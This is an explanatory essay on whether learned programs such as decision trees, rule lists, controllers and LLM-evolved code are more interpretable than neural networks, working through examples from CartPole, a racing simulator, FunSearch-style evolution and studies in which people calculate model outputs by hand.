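# Whether learned programs are more interpretable than neural networks, and what that gains in medicine, driving and science

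## What learned programs are, and what is claimed for them

Machine learning makes a computer model by fitting it to data instead of writing it by hand. Its best-known product is the neural network, a long chain of weighted sums whose weights an algorithm adjusts until the outputs fit the data. A learned program, or programmatic model, also comes from data, but it takes a form that people already write in, such as a set of rules, a decision tree, a formula or source code. Such programs can be small and need little computing power, and software tools can sometimes prove that they behave as they should. But the advantage researchers mention most often is that people can understand them. That would matter a good deal in medicine or driving, where a model's mistakes do harm and somebody has to take responsibility for them.

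The idea of learning programs is older than the current wave of neural networks. Meta-DENDRAL, part of a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s, learned rules for interpreting chemical measurements from examples. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes BACON, a later system by Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and others, which searched for equations that fit numerical data and could rediscover forms of well-known scientific laws. Neural networks then overtook the symbolic tradition because, according to *Neurosymbolic Programming* (Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues, 2021), rules coped badly with uncertain and ambiguous knowledge, and the classical methods could not take in sensory data such as images.

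### One task solved both ways

CartPole is a small control game on which researchers try out their methods. A pole stands on a cart, hinged at the bottom, and at every step the player pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling and the cart from running off the track. Four sensors report the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and velocity. A model that picks an action for each situation, as a player must, is a policy. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play and then searched for a short program that imitates it. With words in place of symbols, the program they print for CartPole reads:

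```
if (sum of recent cart positions) - (latest pole velocity) > 0
then push left
else push right
```

Positions to the right of centre are positive, and so is the velocity of a pole swinging to the right. If the recent positions add up to 0.5 and the pole velocity is 0.2, a reader can subtract to get 0.3 and see that the cart goes left.

Now take a neural network for the same job. Call the sum of positions s and the pole velocity v. Twelve weights are enough, picked by hand in this case to keep the arithmetic simple:

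```
a = max(0,  0.8*s + 0.3*v + 2.0)
b = max(0, -0.5*s + 0.9*v + 1.5)
c = max(0,  0.4*s - 1.0*v + 2.0)
push left if 1.0*a - 2.0*b + 0.5*c > 0, otherwise push right
```

The inputs 0.5 and 0.2 give a = 2.46, b = 1.43 and c = 2.00, for a final sum of 0.60, so the cart goes left again. As long as s and v both stay between −1 and 1, the final sum always equals 2(s − v), and the network and the rule never disagree. Outside that range they can. At s = −3 and v = −2.8, the rule pushes right and the network pushes left, because a has reached its minimum of zero and no longer contributes to the sum. A patient reader could find this with some algebra, but not just by looking at the twelve numbers. The network that Verma and colleagues trained to drive a simulated racing car is much larger, with three layers of 600 nodes each. If every node feeds every node of the next layer, there are 720,000 weights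 between those layers alone, too many to work through by hand.

The rule's oddities are also easy to see. It does not use the pole's angle, so when the cart has kept to the centre and the pole is momentarily still, the difference is zero and the rule pushes right, whichever way the pole leans. A reader cannot tell from the three lines how well the rule performs without running it, because that depends on up to 200 pushes in a row and on the mechanics of the cart. On this game, the programs from Verma and colleagues' method averaged 183 or 143 steps out of 200, depending on how the method fitted the numbers in them. The network averaged almost 198, and the game counts as solved at 195.

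### The families of learned program

The most familiar learned program is the decision tree, which asks yes-or-no questions about the inputs, usually whether one of them exceeds a threshold, and gives its answer at the end of a branch. A rule list works similarly, applying "if … then" rules in order. Logic programs express relations, such as "X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z", and inductive logic programming learns them from examples and background knowledge that people supply. Symbolic regression, the descendant of BACON, searches for both the form and the constants of a formula that fits the data.

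Controllers are small programs that hold a machine to a target, such as a set engine speed. Engineers have long written them by hand. A learned controller keeps the familiar form, but a search sets the numbers and the conditions for switching between settings. In a newer family of learned programs, a large language model (LLM) writes the source code. In LLM-driven program evolution, the model repeatedly rewrites programs and the search keeps the ones that score best. Chaudhuri's *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* describes one such system, FunSearch, which found programs that settle mathematical questions by producing an example.

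Neurosymbolic programs use neural networks for some of their steps. For example, a network might pick out a pedestrian in a camera image, and a readable rule might then determine when to brake. Chaudhuri and colleagues define the neural parts as black-box functions with no specification fixed in advance, so a reader can follow such a program only up to the point where a network takes over.

Most of these methods need a domain-specific language, a small programming language in which the learned program must be written. Before learning starts, a person designs this language and decides which inputs and operations the program may use. Much of what makes the program readable is therefore human work.

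### The claim as its proponents make it

The main experiment of Verma and colleagues was a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. Their program for the accelerator uses two of the 29 available sensors, the car's position across the track and its engine speed. If the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale, and otherwise for 0.40. It then computes:

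acceleration = 3.97 × (target − current speed) + 0.01 × (sum of the recent gaps between target and speed) + 48.79 × (previous speed − current speed)

An engineer will recognise a PID controller, a standard design that reacts to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Someone unfamiliar with the design can do the arithmetic but will struggle to explain why the last term's coefficient is 48.79.

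Verma and colleagues call their policies "compact and human-readable by construction". They write that interpretability is a qualitative matter that experiments cannot easily demonstrate. They report no experiments on people and instead present the accelerator program as evidence. They also say that the programming language, together with the template that restricts it, captures what they consider interpretable. This makes the claim true by definition, because any program the search returns belongs to the language and so counts as interpretable.

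Logic programmers have argued the same way. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) lists among the advantages of inductive logic programming that "learned hypotheses are logic programs, so they are comprehensible by humans". This argument depends entirely on logic programs being comprehensible to humans.

Chaudhuri and colleagues are more careful in their survey, writing that neurosymbolic models are "commonly" easier to interpret than neural networks, and that the benefit is greatest when the learning algorithm favours simpler, more symbolic models. In his later survey, Chaudhuri describes interpreting a program as reading its code step by step and understanding the basic operations of the language. His example is a program that decides from video measurements whether two laboratory mice are sniffing each other. It is right 87 per cent of the time, against 89 for a neural network.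 In his English version, the mice are sniffing if the distance between them is small or, failing that, if their accelerations differ little. This description is clear, but it is a specialist's summary of the program, which computes weighted sums rather than testing whether anything is "small". One of those sums has the weights −0.0007, 0.0055, 0.0051 and −0.0025 and a constant of 3.7426.

One advantage of the racing program is that it replaces the neural network and does the driving, so a reader can tell from its text exactly what the accelerator will do. Many so-called explanations of neural networks are instead separate models that replicate most of a network's behaviour, as *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) points out. When a program imitates a network that stays in control, the reader learns about the network only as far as the two agree.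 The extent of this agreement is the program's fidelity. The CartPole rule has perfect fidelity to the twelve-weight network when s and v are between −1 and 1, but a reader who relied on it outside that range would be wrong about some of the pushes.

Eight years after the racing car, the argument had changed little. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) learn programs that assign factory jobs to machines, and they promise programs that users can understand, verify and edit. The program they show chooses among three well-known rules for picking the next job: most work remaining, fewest operations remaining, or shortest next operation. It chooses by computing up to two weighted sums of five measures, such as the share of machines that are free, which takes twelve learned weights, as many as in the toy network above. They concede that large programs are hard to understand,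 cap the depth of theirs at four, and had ChatGPT put the program into words. They leave studies with human subjects to future work, though such studies are feasible. In *ReShap* (2026), participants look at scenes from Atari games and infer the agent's next action from its policy.

### What "interpretable" can mean

"Interpretability" covers several properties. The standard analysis, Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), distinguishes three kinds of transparency.

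Simulatability is a property of the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton notes that this can mean either that the whole model is small or that a single prediction takes few steps. A decision tree ten questions deep may hold 1,023 questions, but any single case passes through at most ten, so the tree is easy to run even though it is too large to take in at a glance. Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, made the related point that people understand programs that balance how much there is to store against how much there is to compute. His term for this was the "human window", which *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) revives. A huge lookup table needs no calculation but is too big to memorise, while a very compressed program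 may need more steps than anyone can keep in their head.

Decomposability means that each part of a model (each input, parameter and calculation) should have an intuitive explanation. For example, a branch of a decision tree might represent "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The inputs must therefore be meaningful themselves. The online overview *Interpretability in ML* demonstrates this with trees that classify images of digits. A tree three questions deep that uses raw pixel values gets half of the digits right, but its author cannot say why it tests those pixels and no others. A tree of the same size that uses features such as the number of corners makes some sense to a reader but does much worse. Even meaningful parts can mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether the model also includes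 old age, infancy or weak immunity.

Algorithmic transparency is a property of the learning method. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a single solution, but they have no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Learned programs vary in this respect. According to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), GOSDT, a method of growing decision trees, yields trees that are provably as small as possible. The search by Verma and colleagues, however, is quite sensitive to the program it starts from, so the form of a readable result may depend on an arbitrary starting point.

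An influential survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), treats the three properties as levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The pixel tree is a counterexample. A child could follow its three questions to an answer, so it is simulatable, but the questions mean nothing, so it is not decomposable. It is better to treat the properties as separate and check which ones each learned program has. Lipton concludes that no class of model is interpretable in itself, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. If he is right, whether a learned program is interpretable depends on the particular program and on the people who will read it.

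### What would count as evidence

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. They complain that researchers mostly judge it by "you'll know it when you see it", and they propose three levels of evaluation.

The most demanding kind of evaluation is application-grounded: the intended users do their real job with the model, such as doctors making diagnoses, and the experimenter checks whether they catch more errors or discover more. An important baseline is how much explanations from other people help. Human-grounded evaluation is cheaper and uses lay people and simplified tasks. In forward simulation, a participant sees an input and the model or its explanation, and must give the output the model would give, even if that output is wrong.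 In counterfactual simulation, the participant also sees the output and must say what would have to change to get a different one. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) applies this approach to formulas, using multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and about how it behaves when one variable moves within an interval. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a proxy, such as the depth of a tree or the number of terms, and involves no people.

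Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies for interpretability acceptable mainly once experiments with people have validated the class of models being measured. Much of the work on learned programs omits this step. Verma and colleagues prefer the program with fewer "if" statements when two drive about equally fast, and Hu and colleagues limit depth. Both choices are sensible, but neither paper tests whether readers do better as a result.

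Michie had made much the same distinction in the 1980s, and *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* restates his three criteria. A weak learner improves its predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner must also express what it has learned in symbolic form. An ultra-strong learner must teach what it has learned to a human, who then performs better than a human who has studied only the data. To test for ultra-strong learning in CartPole, researchers would show one group of people recordings of good play, give another group the three-line rule, and compare how long each group keeps the pole up.

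Any method that improves with data and outputs a program automatically meets the strong criterion. The phrase "human-readable by construction" means only that a method meets this criterion, though a hospital or regulator will probably take it to mean something closer to ultra-strong.

### Four jobs for a reader

People mostly want a readable model so that they can do four things: work out its output for a given input, predict how it will behave in new cases without running each one, find faults (places where it does something it should not), and change the model or contest its decisions.

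A learned program's output can be easy to calculate by hand even when its behavior in new conditions and the effects of editing it are hard to predict, as the scheduling program by Hu and colleagues illustrates. Anyone with a pocket calculator can work out its output in a minute. If all five measures are 0.5, the first weighted sum is 0.235, which is above zero, so the program takes the job with the most work remaining. If one measure, the spread in the lengths of the waiting operations, rises to 0.7, the first sum drops to −0.133, the second is 0.307, and the program switches to the job with the fewest operations remaining. But a manager who wants to know what the program will do on a day when half the machines are down has to consider all five measures changing at once, and reading the code will not help her much. She can also change a weight in seconds without knowing what else that will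 change in the program's behavior.

What readers need from a program also depends on their jobs. A crash investigator has the inputs from the car's recorder and months to work out the exact output from them, then find the fault if the program had one. This takes simulatability in the sense of a short path through the code, and the total size of the program matters much less. It is harder to tell whether other cars will do the same thing on other roads, because that requires prediction. Doshi-Velez and Kim place such questions about self-driving cars on a scale that runs from checking a fixed list of scenarios, through a broad property like safe urban driving, to general curiosity about how the cars decide.

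A doctor at the bedside has only minutes. She may want to work out one patient's score, but she is especially good at finding a model's faults, because she knows things about patients that the data do not contain. Lipton recalls a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. This was correct in the data, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A doctor who sees asthma lowering the risk will object at once, but she can see this only if the model has a visible part about asthma. Decomposability therefore matters more to her than being able to run the whole model in her head.

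A patient refused treatment because of a model's decision hardly needs to read the model. He wants to know why somebody else received the treatment and he did not, and what he can do about it. Research in philosophy and psychology that *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reviews suggests that a good answer is contrastive (it explains why this outcome occurred instead of another), selective (it gives only the reasons that matter) and allows for a conversation. Lipton adds that if the decision is to be open to challenge, the explanation must rest on falsifiable statements, and there must be some way to dispute them and have the decision changed. A short rule can supply the statements, but the hospital or the law has to provide the way to dispute them. The rule is also no use to the patient if its owner keeps it secret, which is why *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High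 Stakes Decisions* counts a proprietary model as a black box however simple it may be.

A physicist with a learned formula has no decision to contest and may spend days on a single expression. She cares most about whether the formula still holds at energies or distances where nobody has taken data, and whether its terms correspond to anything in nature. She does not much mind needing a computer to evaluate it. A formula whose terms mean nothing to her is little better than a table of predictions, even if she can calculate it by hand.

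## Learning a program from data

Learning a program takes two steps. People fix a language, and an algorithm then searches that language for a program that fits the data.

### Choosing the language

The designer of a domain-specific language chooses the inputs, the operations and the maximum length of a program. The small language that Verma and colleagues use for car racing has constants, sensor readings, basic arithmetic and comparisons, an operation that picks out the reading from a given moment, and another that works through a series of readings and can, for instance, add them up. It still allows far too many programs to search, so they add a sketch, which is a template with some parts left blank. The sketch allows a PID controller, or an "if" that chooses between PID controllers. The condition after the "if" must compare a weighted sum of the latest sensor readings with zero, or join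 several such comparisons with "and" or "or". The search has to find the weights, the controllers' coefficients and the number of branches.

People do much of the design before the program is learned. Verma and colleagues gave the program 29 of the simulator's 89 sensors and had it control acceleration and steering, but not the brake, clutch or gears. They chose a practice mode without pit stops or other race tactics. They limited the running sum to the last five readings and the program to five nested "if" statements. The sketch permits only a PID controller for the accelerator, which is why an engineer recognises the learned program as one.

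The search needs the sketch as much as the reader does. Without it, the algorithm found no program that could finish a lap within its twelve-hour limit. Verma and colleagues could write a good sketch because engineers have used PID controllers for decades. For tasks such as reading X-ray images pixel by pixel, nobody knows what a good program would look like, so nobody can write a sketch for them.

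The choice of operations matters too, because a short program can still be hard going. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) describes a search for programs that swing a pendulum upright and keep it there by imitating a small neural network. After four rounds it found this one, with the angle measured from the upright position:

```
torque = sin(angle) * cos(exp(sign(velocity - 1 + exp(cos(angle))^2)))
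```

It fits on one line and it works, but no engineer thinks about pendulums in terms of the cosine of an exponential of a sign. A sign is either −1 or 1 (or 0 in the case of an exact tie), so that part of the formula can only come to 0.93 or −0.91. It is a roundabout way of writing a switch, and with an "if" the same program reads:

```
if velocity + exp(2*cos(angle)) > 1
then torque = -0.91 * sin(angle)
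else torque =  0.93 * sin(angle)
```

A reader can now make some sense of the program. Near the top, the exponential is large, so the first branch almost always applies, and its torque pushes against the lean. The language included "if", but nothing in the search favored using it.

The remaining choice is how long the program should be, and here somebody had to decide that the fourth round was the better place to stop. By round 56 the same search had produced a program of 121 tokens (function calls plus arguments). It resembled the network more closely but swung the pendulum only slightly better, and *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* describes it as much less interpretable.

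### Searching with a network as the guide

The obvious way to find a good driving program is to change a program a little, race it, and keep the change if the lap improves. This works badly because the score jumps about. One altered condition may make no difference, and the next may put the car into a wall. Verma and colleagues' method, Neurally Directed Program Search, uses a trained network as a guide instead. The algorithm can then compare the program's output with the network's at every moment of a lap, which is a much smoother target than the result of the whole lap. It runs as follows:

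1. Train a neural network to drive by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a numerical reward for driving well.
2. Let the network drive a lap, and record the sensor readings and its actions.
3. Generate a pool of programs that fit the sketch and roughly imitate those actions. Race them all and start from the one with the highest reward.
4. Race the current program for a lap. For every situation it gets into, compute what the network would have done there, and add the pair to the collection.
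5. List templates that resemble the current program, shorter ones first. A template is a program with its constants left blank.
6. Fill in each template's constants so that its outputs differ as little as possible from the network's over the whole collection, and keep the closest program. For the car, Verma and colleagues do this by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to pick the next values to try.
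7. Race the new program. If the reward has gone up, return to step 4. Otherwise stop and keep the previous program.

The search depends on the network, although the finished program does not use it. When Verma and colleagues searched without the network, their program took about twice as long to lap the easier of their two tracks, and they found no program for the harder one.

Without step 4, no program completed a lap on either track. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why imitation fails in this way. A program that has learned only from the network's laps has data only for the places where the network puts the car. As soon as the car drifts a little, the program meets situations that are missing from its data, makes a worse mistake, and the car drifts further.

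They calculate that if an imitator errs with probability ε in the situations the expert gets into, its expected number of mistakes over a run of T steps can grow as large as T²ε, because a mistake can happen at any step and may spoil all the steps after it. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 200 steps, the expected number can reach 40. It would be 0.2 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes.

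Step 4 uses the loop from their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). The imitator acts, the expert labels the resulting situations, and the imitator trains again on all the data collected so far. Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds the extra cost grows only in proportion to T, as long as the expert could recover quickly from the imitator's mistakes.

The guarantee only partly applies to learned programs. It is relative to the best imitation available, and a short program may be unable to imitate a large network well in any situation. The proof also assumes that the learner does nearly as well over the rounds as the best single policy chosen in hindsight, which a local search through programs does not ensure. In addition, an expert network that drives well has rarely been about to hit a wall, so the actions it chooses there may be poor. *Programmatic Policy Extraction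 by Iterative Local Search* gives this as a reason why adding such situations to the training data does not always help.

### The accelerator program by hand

The program this search produced for Aalborg, the harder track, is short enough to work through. Near the centre line, its target engine speed is 0.44. It multiplies the current gap between target and actual engine speed by 3.97, the sum of the last five gaps by 0.01, and the latest drop in engine speed by 48.79, then adds the results.

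If the engine speed has been steady at 0.40, the current gap is 0.04 and contributes 0.159. The five gaps sum to 0.2 and contribute 0.002. The last term is zero because the speed has not changed, so the output is about 0.16.

If the last five readings are instead 0.39 four times and then 0.40, the engine is turning at the same speed as before and is just as far below its target. But the speed has risen by 0.01 since the previous reading, which contributes −0.488. The output is now about −0.33, so the program gives a negative command instead of accelerating. A rise of slightly more than 0.003 in a single step is enough to bring the output to zero.

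So the last term dominates whenever the engine speed is changing, and the running sum hardly matters. If engine speed stays between 0 and 1, the sum never adds or subtracts more than 0.03, so a reader could ignore it. The "if" is also less important than its place at the top of the program suggests. Away from the centre line, the target falls from 0.44 to 0.40, which lowers the output by 0.16, as much as the 0.003 rise in engine speed does. When Verma and colleagues banned "if" statements, laps of Aalborg, which take more than two and a half minutes, took about six seconds longer.

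None of this is hard to find out, but a reader has to calculate it, and has to do so again for the next program. For the other track, the same algorithm and sketch produced an accelerator program that differs only in its numbers. Its targets are 0.64 and 0.60, and its three coefficients are 0.95, 5.02 and 43.89. The table shows both programs applied to a car near the centre line with an engine speed 0.04 below the target, first when the engine speed is steady and then just after it has risen by 0.01.

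| Program and situation | Current gap | Sum of gaps | Change in speed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aalborg, steady | 0.159 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Aalborg, rising | 0.159 | 0.002 | −0.488 | −0.33 |
| Other track, steady | 0.038 | 1.004 | 0 | 1.04 |
| Other track, rising | 0.038 | 1.205 | −0.439 | 0.80 |

In the second program, the running sum outweighs everything else. Someone who had learned from the Aalborg program to ignore the running sum would misjudge the second program completely. A reader can't tell from either program's text what a negative command does to the car, because the simulator clips the program's outputs to its own ranges.

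### Trees trained by gradient descent

Another approach does not use a neural network. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, calculates which small change to each weight would improve the result, then makes those changes. This does not work for ordinary decision trees, because a tiny shift in a threshold usually changes no answers and occasionally flips one from yes to no, so there is no slope to follow.

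Researchers had already got round this by softening the questions. A soft question takes a weighted sum of all the inputs, subtracts a threshold and turns the result into a probability of "yes":

probability of yes = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (weighted sum − threshold)))

The number α sets how steeply the probability climbs from 0 to 1. A soft tree trains well but is hard to read, because every question involves every input and every case goes partly down every branch. After training, the researchers therefore sharpened the tree by keeping only the input with the largest weight in each question and replacing the probability with a yes or no.

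Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, object that sharpening produces a different tree from the one that was trained. In a question like their example, the weights are 2 and 1, and the threshold and α are both 1. For the inputs 2 and 3, the soft question computes 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 and the sharpened one, which drops the second input, computes 4 − 1 = 3, so both give "yes". For the inputs 0 and 3, the soft question computes 0 + 3 − 1 = 2, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.88. The sharpened one computes 0 − 1 = −1, so the sharpened tree takes the "no" branch, which had a probability of only 0.12 in the trained tree.

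Their interpretable continuous control trees, or ICCTs, sharpen the questions at every step of training. The tree always chooses actions using the sharp version, in which each question tests one input and has a definite answer. To adjust the weights, the algorithm calculates the slope as if the tree had used the soft version. This substitution, which programmers call the straight-through trick, makes the slope approximate, but training now rewards the same tree that a person later reads. The inputs dropped from a question also keep their weights, which training continues to update, so one of them can later replace the input in use.

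Each branch of the tree ends in a small formula that computes an output, such as the steering angle, as a weighted sum of a few inputs. The designer sets the number of branches and the number of inputs per formula in advance. A formula with no inputs is just a constant. Letting each formula use all the inputs makes the tree more expressive, but Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that such formulas stop being interpretable when there are many inputs.

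### Rules from facts and examples

Inductive logic programming learns rules from statements instead of numbers. The user supplies background knowledge, examples the rule should cover and examples it should not. The algorithm looks for a rule that, together with the background knowledge, implies all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

Suppose the background knowledge is that Ann is a parent of Bob and of Dan, and that Bob is a parent of Cara. The positive example is that Ann is a grandparent of Cara. The negative examples are that Ann is not a grandparent of Bob, Bob is not a grandparent of Cara, and Dan is not a grandparent of Cara. One common way to search starts with the most general rule and adds conditions:

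- "X is a grandparent of Z", with no conditions, covers the positive example but all three negative ones as well.
- Adding "if X is a parent of some Y" rules out Dan, who has no children. Ann with Bob, and Bob with Cara, still satisfy the rule.
- Adding "and Y is a parent of Z" rules out both of those. Ann and Cara still fit, with Bob as Y, so the search can stop.

The learned program also works for families that were not in the data, which is much of the method's appeal. Four examples were enough because the user had already supplied the idea of a parent. With only birth dates and addresses as background knowledge, the algorithm could only have found a rule about ages and shared addresses. The user also has to restrict the form of the rules. If a rule may name individuals, "Ann is a grandparent of Cara" fits every example but doesn't apply to any other family.

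Under the strict definition, one mislabelled example in real data can exclude the correct rule. Practical systems therefore often accept a few errors in exchange for a shorter rule. The number of errors a condition must remove to be included is another setting that affects which rule the reader sees.

### Programs that a language model writes

Evolutionary search is older than LLMs, and much symbolic regression uses it to find formulas. Older versions changed the code at random, whereas an LLM makes changes that a programmer might make, so many more of the resulting programs run and do something sensible.

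Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. One of their problems was to find as large a cap set as possible, meaning a collection of points on a grid with no three in a line. A person writes an evaluator, a program that checks a proposed set and counts its points. They also write a skeleton, which adds points one at a time in order of priority and skips any that would complete a line. The LLM writes only the function that assigns the priorities.

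In each round, FunSearch picks two stored functions, favoring short, high-scoring ones. It puts them into a prompt in order of score, and the LLM writes the next one in the series. The system runs the new function and discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer. Otherwise it stores the function with its score. To keep the collection varied, FunSearch divides it into separate populations called islands. From time to time it clears the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top function from a surviving island. The published results took on the order of a million samples from the LLM.

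FunSearch's successors removed some of these limits. In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), LLMs change an algorithm's code directly, and *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) describes the step from single short functions to codebases with many files. This gives the search more freedom, but people have more code to read. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. One LLM replaces passages in a stored program, using other successful programs as inspiration, and another rewrites the prompts.

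The same loop can produce policies. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, had GPT-4o write ordinary Python programs that land a simulated spacecraft. The best program has 59 lines and divides the descent into three phases. High up, it fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 1.0 in the simulator's units. The limit drops to 0.5 in the middle phase and 0.2 near the ground. Most people can see at once why the limit drops as the craft descends. Nobody had to design a special language to make the program this readable, because the LLM was trained on a great deal of code by people who write this way.

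People still contributed, though at other stages. Guo and colleagues tried three ways of prompting, with about 45 LLM calls each. The average reward was 67 when the prompts included flight statistics, descriptions of failures and hints about the task, and below 10 with each of the other two. Experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026). For traffic lights, *EvoSignal* (2026) notes that general-purpose systems leave the designer to organise the control logic.

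Without a restrictive language, however, the code's readability depends only on how the LLM tends to write and what the selection rewards. If the evaluator scores only landings, a program loses no points for unclear or misleading names and comments, such as the comment "brake" above a line that fires a side engine.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems, using an LLM to classify every edit. The most common type of edit was a change to numerical constants. On mathematical tasks, the best program typically had 1.33 times as many lines as the starting program and 1.70 times as many constants. On programming-contest tasks, where the starting programs were already long, program size barely changed. About 30 per cent of the lines that the LLMs added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

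The growth in constants is worrying for a reader because each one is a number like 48.79 that is there because it raised the score. Finding these numbers may not have required an LLM. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned only their constants by Bayesian optimisation, with 24 trials each. In 13 of 15 cases, this equalled or beat the run's final score.

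They also reran the prompts that had led to 36 improvements, ten times each. The LLMs almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically recovered about three quarters of the original score. A feature of the winning program may therefore be an accident of one sample, so anyone hoping to learn about the problem from the code should check whether other good programs share that feature.

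Even skilled programmers have trouble identifying the strategy behind evolved code. In *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) showed a run of 50 programs to eight engineers and researchers, all proficient at reading code. They consistently reported that the code and scores did not convey each program's strategy. A co-author with long experience of such systems used to paste the programs into ChatGPT to ask what the idea was. This evidence comes from interviews, which did not test comprehension.

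### Replacing a network or explaining it

The racing program, the ICCT and the lunar lander all perform their tasks themselves, so anything the racing program failed to copy from its network affects only how well it drives.

When the network still makes the decisions and the program only explains them, the explanation is wrong wherever the program's output differs from the network's. Paleja and colleagues object to distilled trees for this reason.

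A decision tree with high fidelity to a network can still fail to explain the network's errors. Suppose a hospital's network sorts 10,000 patients into high and low risk, and a tree agrees with it in 95 per cent of cases. For the other 500 patients, the tree gives the opposite answer, so its reasons are for a decision the network did not make. Suppose also that the network is wrong about 300 patients. All 300 may be among the 500, in which case the tree explains none of the network's errors despite its 95 per cent fidelity. Some overlap is likely, because both models tend to do worse on unusual patients. A patient who wants to contest a mistake is then especially likely to receive an explanation that does not apply to her. Even for the 9,500 patients on whom they agree, the tree and the network may have reached the same answer for different reasons.

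In control tasks, differences between the program and the network accumulate. Over the 200 steps of a CartPole game, a program with 95 per cent fidelity differs from the network at ten steps on average. If these differences occurred independently, the program would match the network at every step in about one game in 28,500.

A fidelity figure also depends on the situations in which it was measured. The relevant situations are the ones reached by whichever system is in control, and those reached by the program can differ from those reached by the network, which is why DAgger is necessary. High fidelity on the network's laps therefore gives little assurance about a program that will do the driving itself.

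Making a program more faithful to the network usually means making it longer. The 121-token pendulum program was the more faithful of the two, but it is too hard to read to be the better explanation of the network.

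## Testing whether people can follow a learned program

People who call a program readable, such as the one-line pendulum program, are predicting that others can follow it. Several teams have tested such predictions, and the results depend heavily on which of the four jobs participants had to do.

### Working out the output by hand

Paleja and colleagues tested their ICCTs, decision trees that end in small formulas, on 34 people with an average age of 25. Each person worked with three models that drive a simulated car: a tree, a paragraph that states a tree's rules in words, and a neural network. Given a model's inputs at one moment of a drive, they had to calculate its two outputs, one for acceleration and one for changing lanes. They did this three times for each model, so the highest possible score per model was six correct answers.

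Participants calculated the tree's outputs more accurately than the network's (p < 0.05, meaning that if the two were equally easy, a gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in twenty). They also worked faster with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable on a 13-item questionnaire (p < 0.001 for time and for ratings). The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly on any of these measures.

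Paleja and colleagues had also expected people to improve more with practice on the tree than on the network, but people were quickest and most accurate on their first attempt, perhaps because they got tired or because the first questions came from moments with fewer cars on the road. The researchers had expected a picture of the traffic to make the models clearer too, but it made little difference, which makes sense if participants were doing arithmetic and not thinking about traffic.

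The experiment tested only the first job, working out an output. What it shows about networks depends on the size of the network people saw, which Paleja and colleagues do not give in their account of the study. For one of the two roads in the study, a stretch of the I-94 highway in Michigan, they had trained networks with 46, 862 and 71,426 parameters. Nobody could work through the largest by hand. The smallest is about the size of one of their trees for the same road, a tree with four branches, two inputs per formula and 49 parameters.

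Even this tree and this network would not take equally long to calculate by hand. Trees do well in hand calculation because a reader can skip most of the tree. For each case here, the reader answers two questions and then works out one pair of formulas, which takes two comparisons and four multiplications and uses only 16 of the 49 parameters. The network has 19 inputs and two outputs, so if it has a single layer in between, its 46 parameters are enough for only two nodes in that layer. Every case still uses every weight, which takes 42 multiplications.

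In an earlier experiment, described in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) gave 15 people three policies for CartPole, a game of balancing a pole on a cart: a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network. For each policy, participants received five sets of sensor readings and had to say what the policy would do. They finished faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as more usable and interpretable (p < 0.0001 for each comparison). The study shows that the tree and the list took less effort, but not that people made fewer mistakes with them, because it doesn't report how many answers were right.

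The neural network in this study was very simple. The version that played CartPole best had no hidden layer, so it only computed weighted sums of the four sensor readings and compared the results. Silva and colleagues also replaced its weights with binary ones to spare the participants frustration. When participants saw the original network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

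But choosing the larger of two weighted sums is the same as checking whether their difference, which is also a weighted sum, is above zero. The CartPole program that Verma and colleagues printed as an example of readable code checks whether a weighted sum of the cart's recent positions and the pole's velocity is above zero. They wrote this kind of rule as three lines of code and called it interpretable. Another team drew it as a network and found that people disliked it, but some of that dislike was probably for the drawing rather than the rule.

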